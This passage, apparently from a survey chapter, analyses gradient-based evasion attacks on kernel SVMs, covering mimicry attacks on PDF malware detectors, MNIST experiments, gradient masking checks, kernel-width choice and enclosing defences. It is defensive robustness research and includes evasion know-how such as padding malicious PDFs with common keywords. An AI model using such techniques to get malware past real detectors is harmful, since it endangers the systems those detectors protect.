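Descent can also fail on a steep slope. In the running example with a Gaussian kernel, γ = 1 and b = 0.2, an attacker starts at −0.5 with a budget of 2. The malicious support vector at 0 pushes the input left with a strength of 0.78, while the legitimate one at 2 pulls it right with a strength of only 0.01. Descent therefore moves left to −2.5, the edge of the budget, where the score is 0.202. It misses the inputs between 1.14 and 1.5, which are also within the budget and have negative scores. The score peaks at about −0.03, and descent from any start to the left of this peak moves away from those inputs.

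Let r be the size of the smallest change to a given input that evades the classifier. A certificate gives a lower limit on r, and a successful attack gives an upper limit. A failed search among changes of size at most ε gives neither, because r may exceed ε or the search may have missed an evading input. In the example, a search among changes of size up to 2 failed even though r is 1.64.

### Drawing the search towards legitimate data

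To reduce such failures, Biggio and colleagues added a term that rewards similarity to known legitimate examples. The attacker then minimises

g(x) − (λ/n) Σᵢ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n legitimate examples, d is a distance, h sets how far the attraction reaches and λ sets its weight. The sum is an estimate of how densely legitimate data surround x. The added term makes the attack a form of mimicry, which means evasion by making a malicious input resemble legitimate training data.

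There are two reasons to add a term that keeps the search near the data. First, plain descent can end in a region without data, where the input may or may not evade the classifier. Second, attackers who don't know the classifier may train a substitute, called a surrogate, on their own data. The surrogate is least likely to agree with the real classifier where neither had any training data.

In the running example, setting λ = 6 and h = 2 makes the attraction towards the legitimate example at 2 outweigh the score's slope at −0.5, so the search moves right. The score first rises from 0.98 to 1.18 at the peak, then falls to −0.47 at 1.5, the other edge of the budget.

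The density term can also make an otherwise successful attack fail. With b = −0.2 and a budget of 1, plain descent from −0.5 moves left to −1.5 and evades with a score of −0.09. With the density term, the search moves right and stops at 0.5, where the score is 0.47. Biggio and colleagues warn in their 2014 chapter that the term can make an attack miss evading inputs in empty regions, especially when the budget is small.

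### Evading a detector of malicious PDF files

The 2013 experiments used about 100 features, each counting one keyword in a PDF file, with counts capped at 100. An attacker with full knowledge ran gradient descent on the real classifier's score. An attacker with limited knowledge knew the features and the type of classifier. This attacker trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by querying the real classifier, then attacked the surrogate.

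When the attacker had full knowledge of the classifier, adding 5 to 10 keywords got malicious files past the linear SVM almost every time, whatever the value of the regularization parameter C. In most cases the attack repeatedly added the same keyword, "Linearized", which is common in legitimate files. The Gaussian SVM was harder to evade. Attackers with limited knowledge were only slightly less successful, so keeping the classifier secret offered little protection.

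Biggio and colleagues then added the density term, with λ = 500, h = 10 and at most the 50 nearest legitimate files. Against the linear SVM, fewer attacks succeeded because plain descent already moves in the best direction. Against the Gaussian SVM with γ = 1, the term significantly raised the success rate of attackers with full knowledge, so the first test had overstated this classifier's robustness. Attackers with limited knowledge did not improve significantly against the Gaussian SVM.

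The comparison between the two SVMs is uneven, since the attack finds the true minimum of a linear score but only a local minimum of a Gaussian one. Some of the Gaussian SVM's advantage may be real, but the experiment cannot show how much.

Under plain descent, neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust than either SVM. Biggio and colleagues attribute this to flat regions where the search stopped after a few steps or could not start. Adding the density term made many more attacks succeed. Part of the flatness came from the network's last operation, which turns a score h into a probability 1/(1 + exp(−h)). At h = 10, this operation multiplies every slope by about 0.00005. An attacker can avoid this factor by descending on h, which doesn't change the label the network gives any input.

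### How often descent fails on handwritten digits

In *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, Han and Rubinstein (2017) measured how often plain gradient descent fails against Gaussian SVMs. For each pair of MNIST digits, they trained SVMs on the images of those two digits from a set of 10,000 training images, then attacked images from the test set. The first step changed the most affected pixel by 5 to 10 grey levels, and later steps grew with the square root of the step number. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the predicted class within 30 steps. The table gives their results for 1s and 2s.

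| γ | Accuracy without attack | Attacks on 1s that succeeded | Attacks on 2s that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.4% | 100% | 94.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% | 17.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% | 11.3% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% | 15.2% |
| 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% | 12.9% |

Every attack on linear SVMs succeeded. The regularization parameter C was 50,000 in all rows except the last, where it was 10, but Han and Rubinstein found that C mattered much less than γ.

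These runs did not limit the total change, and a straight walk from any 1 to a real 2 that the SVM classifies correctly would take at most 18 steps of the sizes they used. An evading input was therefore within reach of every attack on a 1. The 1.5% measures how often descent found one, and it gives no lower limit on the distance from the 1s to the boundary. The table therefore does not show that a narrow kernel protects the 1s.

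According to Han and Rubinstein, descent can fail by getting stuck in a flat region or by moving in the wrong direction. On a toy data set with two features, SVMs with γ = 100 and γ = 10,000 both classified every test point correctly. Descent from two starting points crossed the boundary of the SVM with γ = 100. From the same points, descent on the SVM with γ = 10,000 moved away from the boundary or needed many more steps to reach it.

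They also derive the value of γ at which the search reverses direction. Suppose a malicious input is at 0, a malicious support vector is at 1 with coefficient 1, and a legitimate support vector is at 3 with coefficient −1. The malicious support vector pushes the input left with strength proportional to exp(−γ), and the legitimate one pulls it right with strength proportional to 3exp(−9γ). The two balance at γ = (ln 3)/8, or about 0.137. Below this value the search moves towards the legitimate support vector, and above it the search moves away from both.

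In a second set of runs, the ℓ1 change had to stay below 39.2 and the change to any one pixel below 0.3. The success rate against 1s fell from 99.5% at γ = 0.01 to 30.4% at γ = 0.1. Some attacks may have failed because the classifier was robust, with no evading input within these limits, but the experiment does not distinguish those cases from searches that missed an evading input.

The ten-class experiment is more informative because it includes a second attack. The SVM scores each digit and predicts the one with the highest score. With γ = 0.5, descent on the highest score f₁ succeeded on 24.4% of test images for one SVM and 23.7% for another. Han and Rubinstein then used descent on the ratio f₁/f₂, where f₂ is the second-highest score. This attack succeeded on every image they tried, against both SVMs and three more of the same type. The average ℓ1 change was about 18, about the same as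 in the successful attacks on f₁ alone. The first attack therefore failed on about three quarters of the images only because its objective was poor.

Descent on the ratio moves the input in the direction

f₁∇f₂ − f₂∇f₁.

If both scores are positive, this raises the second score and lowers the first, with more weight on raising the second. Descent on f₁ alone ignores f₂ and can lower both scores without changing their order. Han and Rubinstein argue that descent on the difference f₁ − f₂ can fail in the same way.

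Kernel width seemed to matter a great deal under the first attack, since about 92% of attempts succeeded at γ = 0.05. The ratio attack succeeded every time at every γ tested between 0.01 and 10. Success rates alone do not show whether a narrower kernel changes the true distance to the boundary.

Even attackers who did not know the classifier did better than plain descent did with full knowledge of it. Han and Rubinstein used the ratio attack to alter images against one SVM, then tested the altered images on a second SVM trained on different images. The second SVM misclassified 65% to 72% of them.

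The ratio attack can fail when f₂ is negative, because the direction above then raises both scores and may leave their order unchanged. On USPS, a set of digits scanned from envelopes, f₂ was always negative and the attack succeeded on 71.2% of images, compared with 38.2% for descent on f₁. On MNIST, attempts to turn other digits into a 0 usually failed because the score for 0 was always negative. Turning the image into a 6 first, and then into a 0, doubled the success rate, so the direct attack had missed some evading inputs.

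### Support-vector separation as a predictor

Han and Rubinstein also looked for a way to predict the success of descent without running it. They measured the distance from each support vector to the nearest support vector of the other class, and calculated the share for which this distance was at most 2/√γ. Two inputs at exactly this distance have a similarity of 0.018, and a point midway between them has a similarity of 0.37 to each. At much larger distances, neither support vector has much effect on the gradient in the gap between the classes.

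For attacks on 1s, the share predicted the success rate well. At γ = 0.125, the share was 35.0% and the success rate 36.3%. At γ = 0.5, they were 0.1% and 1.5%. The prediction was much worse for attacks on 2s at γ = 0.05, where the share was 59.3% but the success rate only 17.0%. On USPS, the share for attacks meant to turn 1s into 0s was still 98.3% at γ = 0.06, although only 8.0% of them succeeded.

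The predictor leaves out the bias, the sizes of the coefficients and the position of the attacked input, all of which affect the distance to the boundary. In the running example, lowering b from 0.2 to −0.2 makes descent from −0.5 succeed after a move of 0.77, although γ and the support vectors are the same as before. The ratio attack is further evidence against reading the predictor as a measure of robustness. At γ = 0.5, the share was 0.1% for each of the three pairs of MNIST digits they tested, yet the ratio attack always succeeded in the ten-class task. (This comparison is indirect, because the shares come from SVMs trained on two digits.)

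The predictor therefore seems to measure how hard the search is for one particular attack. Han and Rubinstein conclude that wider separation between the classes' support vectors makes a model more secure, but they also say they do not mean that a larger γ makes it robust. Their results support this caveat better than the conclusion. A defender could still use the predictor as a warning, since a low share suggests that plain descent will make the classifier look more robust than it is.

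### Gradient masking and how to test for it

A gradient-based attack can fail because the gradients are uninformative, even though evading inputs exist nearby. Researchers call this gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for neural networks from one leading conference. Seven depended on masking, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. In some defences the gradients did not exist or were wrong, in others they varied randomly, and in others they vanished or exploded. A classifier with a narrow Gaussian kernel has vanishing gradients even without a defence.

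Gradients can be masked without vanishing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts gradients as masked if their direction helps little in finding the nearest evading inputs. By this definition, the gradient at the starting point −0.5 in the running example is masked, even though the slope there is steep. The table shows how several standard checks perform on that example, with b = 0.2 and a budget of 2 unless stated otherwise.

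| Search | Where it ends | Score there |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from −0.5 | −2.5 | 0.202 |
| Gradient-free descent from −0.5, with probes of 0.1 | −2.5 | 0.202 |
| Descent from −0.5 with an unlimited budget | left of −2.5 | about 0.2 |
| Descent from 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.473 |
| Descent from −0.5 with the density term | 1.5 | −0.473 |

A gradient-free attack uses only the classifier's scores. A common example, SPSA, picks a random direction, compares the scores at a small step forwards and backwards along it, and averages many such comparisons to estimate the gradient. An attacker with access to the gradients has more information, so if the gradient-free attack does better, something is wrong with the gradient-based one.

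This check works well when the score has many tiny bumps that make the gradient misleading, because the probes span the bumps. On a smooth score, short probes give almost the same slope as the gradient, so the search goes wrong in the same way. A Gaussian-kernel score is smooth, so passing this check does little to rule out the failures that Han and Rubinstein found. Yadav and colleagues used SPSA in this way and found masking only in Laplacian classifiers with random features.

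Several starting points help if at least one lies on the right side of the peak. Random points close to the original input may all lie on the same slope. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) that an attack can also start from an example of the target class. For a kernel classifier, a legitimate support vector is an obvious choice. The attacker projects it back into the budget, which gives the start at 1.5 in the table.

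A different objective can find evading inputs that the first one missed, as the density term and the ratio attack did. Plain descent on the score is a natural first choice with two classes, but with ten it does not directly optimize for success, which requires another class to score higher than the original one.

Raising the budget tests the search. If the permitted region contains inputs that the classifier assigns to each class, an attack with an unlimited budget should always succeed. If it fails, as in the third row of the table, the search is faulty. The success rate should also rise with the budget. Athalye and colleagues list two other signs of a faulty search: a single-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, or random sampling finds evading inputs where gradient descent finds none. Random sampling is a weak test in hundreds of dimensions because evading inputs may fill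 only a tiny part of the permitted region.

An attack can also fail because of a flaw in its implementation or because it stops too early. Pintor and colleagues found that the versions of projected gradient descent in four widely used software libraries returned the last input of the search, even if an earlier one had evaded the classifier. They judge that an attack needs more or longer steps if its last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement. Han and Rubinstein's limit of 30 steps probably cut some attacks short, since they acknowledge that more steps would have raised the success rate.

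Pintor and colleagues caution that even when none of their indicators shows a problem, a stronger attack may still succeed. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) shows by counterexample that the absence of all five of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs does not rule out masking as the main source of apparent robustness.

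## Choosing the kernel and its width

Defenders usually choose a kernel and its width by trying several settings and keeping the one with the highest accuracy on clean data, as Yadav and colleagues did. Advice on choosing for robustness instead is conflicting, especially on width.

### Matching the kernel to the attack

Russu and colleagues advise a Laplacian kernel with the ℓ1 distance against sparse attacks and a Gaussian kernel against dense ones. They argue that the attacker's change affects how far the score falls only through its size in the kernel's distance, and that an attacker with a sparse budget keeps the ℓ1 size small while one with a dense budget keeps the ℓ2 size small. A kernel that uses the same distance as the attacker should therefore keep the altered input close to the original in feature space.

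The first premise comes from the 2016 bound, which is invalid for both kernels once some coefficients are negative. One can still calculate how far a single similarity can move. In an example with black-and-white images of 784 pixels, a malicious image is itself a support vector, and a legitimate support vector differs from it in 50 pixels. With γ = 0.02 for the Gaussian and the ℓ1 Laplacian and γ = 0.141 for the ℓ2 Laplacian, every kernel gives these two images the same similarity, 0.368. The attacker has either a sparse (ℓ1) budget of 9 or a dense (ℓ2) budget of 3, and flipping nine pixels uses up either one.

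| Worst case for each similarity | Gaussian | Laplacian, ℓ1 | Laplacian, ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: to the malicious example, falls from 1 to | 0.835 | 0.835 | 0.654 |
| Sparse: to the legitimate example, rises from 0.368 to | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| Dense: to the malicious example, falls from 1 to | 0.835 | 0.186 | 0.654 |
| Dense: to the legitimate example, rises from 0.368 to | 0.718 | 0.562 | 0.562 |

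The ℓ1 Laplacian is weak against dense attacks. Changing every pixel by only 0.107 gives a change with an ℓ2 size of 3 but an ℓ1 size of 84, which removes most of the similarity to the malicious example. The Gaussian kernel has no matching weakness against sparse attacks, because within the pixel limits a change with an ℓ1 size of 9 never has an ℓ2 size above 3. The Laplacian's only advantage over the Gaussian is that the similarity to the legitimate example rises less.

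No single change is the worst for both similarities, so the effect on the score can't be read from the table. With coefficients of +1 and −1 and no bias, the malicious image scores 0.632. The worst sparse attack lowers this to 0.395 under both the Gaussian and the ℓ1 Laplacian. The worst dense attack lowers it to 0.117 under the Gaussian and about 0.07 under the ℓ1 Laplacian. With a bias of b = −0.1, a dense attacker could evade the Laplacian classifier but not the Gaussian one. In this example, the advice holds for dense attacks, but the choice between these kernels makes no difference for sparse ones.

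The choice between the Gaussian kernel and the ℓ1 Laplacian makes no difference when every feature is 0 or 1. The ℓ1 distance between two such inputs equals their squared ℓ2 distance, since both count the features that differ, so the two kernels are the same function when they have the same γ. This applies to a spam filter that records which words are present, which is one of the clearest cases for a sparse budget.

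Russu's own experiment doesn't test the advice either, because it applied sparse attacks to three Laplacian SVMs that detect malicious PDF files and included no Gaussian SVM for comparison.

### Evidence from the other Laplacian kernel

Yadav and colleagues compared Gaussian and Laplacian kernels under attack, but their Laplacian uses the ℓ2 distance. As the table shows, a faint change in every pixel affects this version much less than the ℓ1 version. They also tested only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attack budgets. Their results are useful for choosing between these two kernels, but provide little evidence about matching the kernel's norm to the attack's.

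Even between the Laplacian and Gaussian kernels, the ranking depends on the training loss. Under a gradient-based attack that could change each pixel by up to 20/255, a Laplacian SVM kept 34.8% accuracy on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and a Gaussian SVM kept 8.3%. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the Laplacian SVM kept 60.4% and the Gaussian 49.5%. The order reversed with the logistic loss. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 40/255 on KMNIST, the Gaussian classifier kept 73.4% and the Laplacian one 12.5%.

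Each model also had its own width, chosen for clean accuracy, so these differences may come partly from the width rather than the shape of the kernel.

### The disagreement over width

Russu recommends a smaller γ, and so a wider kernel, because it gives a smoother function. This advice also comes from the 2016 formula, but the function-norm bound offers some support for it. For small changes and a Gaussian kernel, the bound is proportional to √γ · ‖f‖, so a smaller γ lowers it if ‖f‖ stays the same. But ‖f‖ also depends on γ, because training finds new coefficients for each width.

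Han and Rubinstein concluded that an SVM is harder to evade by gradient descent when it is less smooth, but their ratio attack succeeded on MNIST at every kernel width they tried.

The sizes of the successful changes are more informative, and they suggest the opposite conclusion. In the ten-class MNIST task, successful plain descent against SVMs with a wide kernel (γ = 0.05) took an average ℓ1 change of about 40, while the ratio attack took about 18 against those with a narrow kernel (γ = 0.5). This suggests that the wider kernel kept images further from the boundary, but the evidence is weak. The wide kernel was tested with the less efficient attack, which may have made larger changes than necessary. The SVMs also differed in the cost parameter C (1,000 for the wide kernel and 10 for the narrow one) and in clean accuracy (about 87% and 95%).

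In the newest measurements, from 2026, Yadav and colleagues found higher robust accuracy with narrower kernels (shorter length scales), at least for the Laplacian kernel. This contrasts with the 2016 advice to favour wide kernels.

### Refitting a classifier at different widths

A classifier with two training examples shows how both can be right. The malicious example is at 0 and the legitimate one is at 2. We train an SVM with a Gaussian kernel and a C large enough that both examples lie exactly on the margin. The coefficients are then ±1/(1 − exp(−4γ)), and by symmetry b = 0. The last three columns of the table give the distance from the malicious example to the nearest boundary, with the trained bias and after a defender shifts the bias by 0.2 in either direction.

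| γ | Size of coefficients | Function norm | Steepest slope | Distance, b = −0.2 | Distance, b = 0 | Distance, b = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.03 | 2.46 | 1.10 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.41 | 2.71 | 0.40 | 1 | 1.60 |

The narrowest kernel has the steepest slope, which is the premise of the 2016 advice. But the wide kernel needs coefficients three times as large to bring the examples to scores of +1 and −1, because it barely distinguishes them. This raises its function norm and offsets most of its smoothness. Increasing γ 20-fold, from 0.1 to 2, therefore raises the steepest slope by only 17%.

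A flatter function helps only if the score of the malicious example doesn't shrink with it. If the coefficients stayed at ±1, widening the kernel from γ = 2 to γ = 0.1 would reduce the steepest slope from 1.29 to 0.36, which would look much safer. But it would also reduce the example's score from 1.00 to 0.33, and the boundary would stay at 1.

At b = 0 the width does not affect the true distance, but it greatly changes the radius the defender can certify. The function-norm bound gives a certified radius of 0.93 at γ = 0.1, 0.38 at γ = 2 and 0.17 at γ = 10. Advice based on such bounds will therefore favour wide kernels even when the true distance is the same for all of them.

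When the bias b is non-zero, narrowing the kernel does change the true distance, and the sign of b determines whether it grows or shrinks. At γ = 10 and b = −0.2, the classifier accepts as legitimate everything more than 0.40 from the malicious example. At b = +0.2, it accepts only inputs within 0.40 of the legitimate example, so the attacker must travel 1.60. A narrower kernel shrinks the region around the example whose class has the opposite sign to b, so it makes a malware detector harder to evade if b is positive and easier to evade if b is negative.

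With more data, the width also changes which training examples become support vectors. In Han and Rubinstein's SVMs for telling 3s from 4s, the distances between support vectors of opposite classes first grew and then shrank as γ fell from 0.5. Any rule that robustness always rises or always falls with γ would have to hold despite such reversals.

Russu also proposes a smaller γ for malicious training examples only, so that they influence points farther away. This makes the similarity asymmetric, so standard SVM training may not converge. Russu therefore uses each input's similarities to the training examples as features for a linear SVM. In the PDF experiment, with 5,000 files for training and 5,000 for testing, this method detected more malware under sparse attack than an ordinary Laplacian SVM did. Penalizing errors on the two classes unequally worked better still.

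### The 2026 ablations

Yadav and colleagues varied one setting at a time in kernel ridge regression without a bias. They tested on FashionMNIST, KMNIST, SVHN and QMNIST (a digit dataset closely related to MNIST).

**Length scale.** They kept the ridge penalty fixed and varied the length scale σ. For the Laplacian kernel, a smaller σ often lowered accuracy on clean images but raised it under stronger attacks. For the Gaussian kernel, the effect was less consistent and depended more on the data set. Their main-text summary that a lower length scale increases robustness is therefore too general.

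These tests used projected gradient descent. The gradient-free check covered kernel machines tuned for clean accuracy, so it is weaker evidence about the shortest length scales. Some of the measured gain at those length scales could therefore come from the attack failing.

The paper gives exact figures for one narrow kernel, a Gaussian with σ = 0.05 on SVHN. It compares this kernel with a recursive feature machine, which starts from the same kernel and learns a matrix M that rescales the input.

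| Largest change per pixel | Gaussian kernel, σ = 0.05 | After learning M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.6% | 82.5% |
| 2/255 | 53.9% | 56.6% |
| 4/255 | 46.0% | 36.1% |
| 8/255 | 34.4% | 21.3% |
| 20/255 | 21.3% | 9.8% |
| 55/255 | 13.6% | 1.4% |

The plain kernel's accuracy falls slowly but starts low. Learning M adds 20 points on clean images, but this advantage is gone by a budget of 4/255. M effectively gives the kernel a different width in each direction, narrower where the score changes fastest. Narrowing the kernel along the most informative directions can therefore have the opposite effect on robustness from narrowing it equally in all directions.

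The value σ = 0.05 can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the inputs. If pixels ran from 0 to 1 with no further scaling, it would correspond to γ = 200, and two images at a squared distance of 50 would have a similarity of exp(−10,000), which a computer rounds to zero. The kernel reached 62.6% accuracy, so it presumably worked on rescaled images. Because γ and σ depend on the input scale, a defender cannot copy their values from one study to another.

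**Smoothness.** The Matérn family has a second parameter, ν, which sets how smooth the functions are. The Laplacian with the ℓ2 distance has ν = 1/2, and the Gaussian is the limit as ν grows. In between, ν = 3/2 gives the kernel

k(x, z) = (1 + √3 r/σ) exp(−√3 r/σ), where r = ‖x − z‖₂.

Yadav and colleagues tested ν = 1/2, 3/2, 5/2 and the Gaussian limit. They used the same σ and ridge penalty for every ν, choosing values that kept clean accuracy close to the best in their search. Robust accuracy fell as ν rose on SVHN, KMNIST and QMNIST. On FashionMNIST, the four kernels had similar robust accuracy, with no clear pattern.

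This comparison doesn't fully separate smoothness from width. At the same σ, similarity falls to one half at a distance of 0.69σ for the Laplacian and 1.18σ for the Gaussian. At 3σ, the Laplacian has the higher similarity, 0.050 compared with 0.011. The less smooth kernels are thus narrower at short range but have longer tails. A shorter length scale also raised robust accuracy for the Laplacian, so some of the apparent benefit of a small ν may come from width.

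With a Laplacian kernel and fixed σ, small and moderate values of the ridge penalty λ made little difference. Large values improved accuracy under stronger attacks on FashionMNIST, KMNIST and QMNIST, but somewhat reduced clean accuracy. On SVHN, they did not consistently help.

The equation that kernel ridge regression solves, (K + λI)α = Y, helps to explain this. Here K holds the similarities between training examples and Y holds the target scores. The penalty λ multiplies the part of the fit that belongs to an eigenvalue μ of K by μ/(μ + λ), so it has little effect on parts where μ is much larger than λ. When λ exceeds every eigenvalue, α is close to Y/λ. All training examples then have nearly equal influence, and the classifier compares an input's total similarity to each class.

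When the kernel is very narrow, K is close to the identity matrix. The penalty then divides every coefficient by 1 + λ, which does not change any predicted labels if the classifier has no bias term.

The evidence from linear SVMs is similar, and the attack is more reliable on them. A larger C weakens regularisation, as a smaller λ does. When Han and Rubinstein raised C from 1,000 to 20,000 in the ten-class task, clean accuracy rose from about 89% to between 91% and 92%, while the average ℓ1 change needed to fool the classifiers fell from about 28 to 18.

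### Very wide and very narrow kernels

A very wide Gaussian kernel behaves like a linear one. When γ‖x − z‖² is small for all inputs of interest, the kernel is close to 1 − γ‖x − z‖². Substituting this into the decision function gives a term −γ‖x‖² Σᵢ αᵢ, which vanishes in an SVM because the coefficients sum to zero. What remains is

g(x) ≈ 2γ (Σᵢ αᵢxᵢ)·x + constant.

When γ is small, the classifier's boundary is flat within the range of the data, so it has the same blind spots there as a linear classifier. It also needs large coefficients. In the two-example classifier they are about 1/(4γ), or 250 at γ = 0.001, so a cap C below that value would prevent training from fitting the data.

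Widening the kernel does not always make the classifier linear. In a machine without a bias, the coefficients need not sum to zero, so the squared term can remain and curve the boundary. A very wide Laplacian kernel is close to 1 − γ‖x − z‖, which leaves a weighted sum of distances to the training examples, and that sum is generally not linear.

At the other extreme, a very narrow kernel gives ordinary test inputs scores close to the limit value, so the bias determines their label. Without a bias, a narrow Gaussian kernel approaches a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the similarity to the closest training example becomes far larger than the rest. Its boundary lies halfway between neighbouring examples of different classes, however steep the kernel is. This is one reason the narrow kernels of Yadav and colleagues need not be fragile, while an SVM with an equally narrow kernel and an unfavourable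 bias could be useless.

Islam and Shihavuddin (2026), in *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection*, give an example of how a narrow kernel can look more robust than it is. They attacked Gaussian SVMs trained to detect cyberattacks on a power grid, varying only the kernel width, with C and the attack fixed. Under attack, the narrow kernel (γ = 4.19) scored about the same as a detector that labels every input an attack. The wide kernel (γ = 0.126) scored worse because the attack inverted its predictions.

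The attacker altered inputs from both classes, so a detector that gives every input the same label still gets one class right. The narrow kernel's higher score is therefore not evidence that it could still tell the classes apart. If the attacker had altered only malicious inputs, such a detector would have scored 100% or 0% on them, depending on the label.

### Polynomial kernels

A polynomial kernel has no width, but its degree p has a comparable role. A change δ to the input x alters x·z by δ·z, and raising the result to the power p magnifies the effect. Take an image with 100 white pixels and a support vector identical to it, with c = 1. Turning nine white pixels black lowers the linear part, x·z + c, from 101 to 92. A dense change with the same ℓ2 size, 3, can lower it to 71. These two changes reduce the kernel value to 91% and 70% of its original size at degree 1, and to 76% and 35%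 at degree 3.

As with a narrow Gaussian kernel, the greater sensitivity of a higher-degree polynomial kernel doesn't imply a closer boundary, because training finds different coefficients for each degree. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) compared linear, quadratic, cubic and Gaussian SVMs on an MNIST task, measuring how large a change was needed to switch the label. The more flexible classifiers were both more accurate and more robust, and the Gaussian SVM with the smaller width parameter, σ² = 0.1, did well on both measures. For nonlinear kernels, the measured sizes are only upper limits on the smallest change that would switch the label.

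## Accepting only inputs near the legitimate data

Russu argues that an attack that only moves far from the known malicious examples exploits a weakness in the learning algorithm, while mimicry exploits a weakness in the features. If a malicious file has exactly the same feature values as a legitimate one, every classifier that uses those features gives both files the same score, whatever its kernel, width or bias.

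A decision function is enclosing if it accepts as legitimate only a bounded region around the legitimate data. An attacker then can't evade detection just by moving an input far from the training data, and an input that mimics legitimate data can differ from it only by a limited amount. Suppose b is positive and A is the sum of |αᵢ| over the legitimate support vectors. Malicious support vectors can only raise the score, so an input at distance D from the nearest legitimate support vector scores at least b − A·κ(D). It can evade detection only if κ(D) is greater than b/A.

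In the running example (Laplacian kernel, support vectors at 0 and 2), an evading input must lie within a distance of ln(1/b) from the legitimate support vector. This distance is 1.61 for b = 0.2 and 0.69 for b = 0.5. The table gives the exact regions.

| b | Accepted as legitimate | Distance an attacker at 0 must move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | everything above 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 1.27 to 3.46 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.64 to 2.55 | 1.64 |
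| 0.8 | 1.94 to 2.08 | 1.94 |

Raising b to 0.8 leaves almost no room for legitimate inputs, yet it less than doubles the distance the attacker must move. That distance can never exceed 2, because the classifier accepts an exact copy of the legitimate example whenever it accepts the example itself. At b = 0.865 the classifier rejects everything.

### Training for a positive limit value

Raising b after training also raises the scores of legitimate inputs. Mendes Júnior and colleagues instead add a term for b to the training problem. With negative scores for legitimate inputs, their objective becomes

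½‖f‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ − λb.

The new term favors a large b, and λ sets how strongly. The condition on the coefficients changes from Σᵢ αᵢ = 0 to Σᵢ αᵢ = −λ, so the legitimate coefficients outweigh the malicious ones.

In the running example with a large C, ordinary training gives coefficients of ±1.16 and b = 0, and the classifier accepts everything above 1. With λ = 0.5, the coefficients become 0.91 and −1.41, and b becomes 0.28. The two training examples still score +1 and −1, but the classifier now accepts only inputs between 1.12 and 3.51. Raising b to 0.28 after ordinary training would also limit acceptance to a region around the legitimate example, but would weaken that example's score from −1 to −0.72.

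Because C caps every coefficient, λ cannot exceed C times the number of legitimate examples. Mendes Júnior and colleagues prove that a suitable λ exists if C is at least 1. They try several values of λ and discard any that give b the wrong sign. They have no proof that the sign will stay right when the classifier trains on the full data, but it always did in their experiments. If it does not, they advise raising λ and retraining.

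They tested the method on problems where 3, 6, 9 or 12 classes were available in training and the others appeared only in the test. It ranked first on most of their accuracy measures, with two more complicated methods close behind. The unfamiliar inputs were ordinary examples of other classes, though, and no attacker had chosen them. The method also guarantees only that the accepted region is bounded, and the region can still be large. If b is later lowered to reduce false alarms, even that guarantee may no longer hold.

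### Unequal costs and unequal widths

Russu and colleagues report that penalizing errors on the two classes unequally and changing the kernel parameters produce functions that better enclose the legitimate data. Let C₊ be the cap on the coefficients of malicious examples and C₋ the cap for legitimate ones.

Penalising errors on malicious examples more heavily than errors on legitimate ones favours enclosing the legitimate data. The effect on b is easiest to see when the classes have equally many examples and the kernel is so narrow that each example resembles only itself. With C₋ = 0.6 and C₊ at least 1, the coefficients are ±0.6 and b is +0.4. Malicious training examples then score 1, legitimate ones −0.2 and remote inputs 0.4, so the classifier encloses the legitimate data. Swapping the two penalties gives b = −0.4, and remote inputs count as legitimate.

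This is the opposite of the advice Russu drew from the invalid 2016 formula. Russu also warns that the best costs may be very different if the engineer later resets b. In the example above, the two classifiers have the same coefficients, so resetting b to the same value would make them identical. With a wider kernel, unequal costs can also change the relative sizes of the coefficients, and so the shape of the accepted region. Resetting b cannot undo that change. This may be why unequal costs helped Russu's kernel classifiers much more than the linear ones.

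Using a smaller γ for malicious examples can also enclose the legitimate data, because the malicious examples then have more influence at long range than the legitimate ones. In the running example with b = 0, lowering γ to 0.5 for the malicious support vector reduces the accepted region from everything above 1 to the interval from 1.33 to 4. Far enough from the data, a negative b still outweighs the influence of the examples. With b = −0.1, the classifier also accepts everything more than about 4.6 to the left of the malicious example.

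Separate widths break the symmetry that a kernel must have as an inner product. The similarity between the inputs at 0 and 2 is now 0.368 if the malicious one is the support vector and 0.135 if the legitimate one is. Russu's workaround, a linear SVM that takes the similarities as its features, avoids this problem but weakens the argument for enclosing. The linear SVM can give any similarity a positive or negative weight, so a malicious training example need not raise the scores of inputs near it.

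In Russu's PDF experiment, both methods beat the ordinary Laplacian SVM under attack, and unequal costs helped more. The classifiers used 100 features that count JavaScript function calls. The simulated attacker could only raise these counts, and Russu chose features with higher counts in malicious files to make mimicry harder.

These results don't show that enclosing caused the improvement. Russu tuned all the classifiers against simulated attacks, but doesn't report which class ended up with the higher cost or what sign b had. The mix of files may also have helped. Of the 17,826 files in the collection, 71% were malicious, and with a very narrow kernel this mix would give b = +0.41 even at equal costs. On a mail server that receives mostly harmless attachments, the mix would be reversed.

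### Adding a one-class SVM

A one-class SVM trains on legitimate examples only and learns a region that contains most of them. With positive scores for inputs outside the region, its decision function is

g(x) = ρ − Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with αᵢ ≥ 0 and ρ > 0.

The limit value ρ is always positive, so a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel encloses the legitimate data by construction. A parameter ν caps the share of legitimate training examples that fall outside the region, so with ν = 0.01 at most 1% do. New legitimate inputs can fall outside more often, particularly if legitimate software changes after training.

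The drawback is that a one-class SVM learns nothing from known malware. If a malicious file lies close to the legitimate data, the boundary does not bend to exclude it. Russu therefore combines three classifiers:

1. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, trains on both classes.
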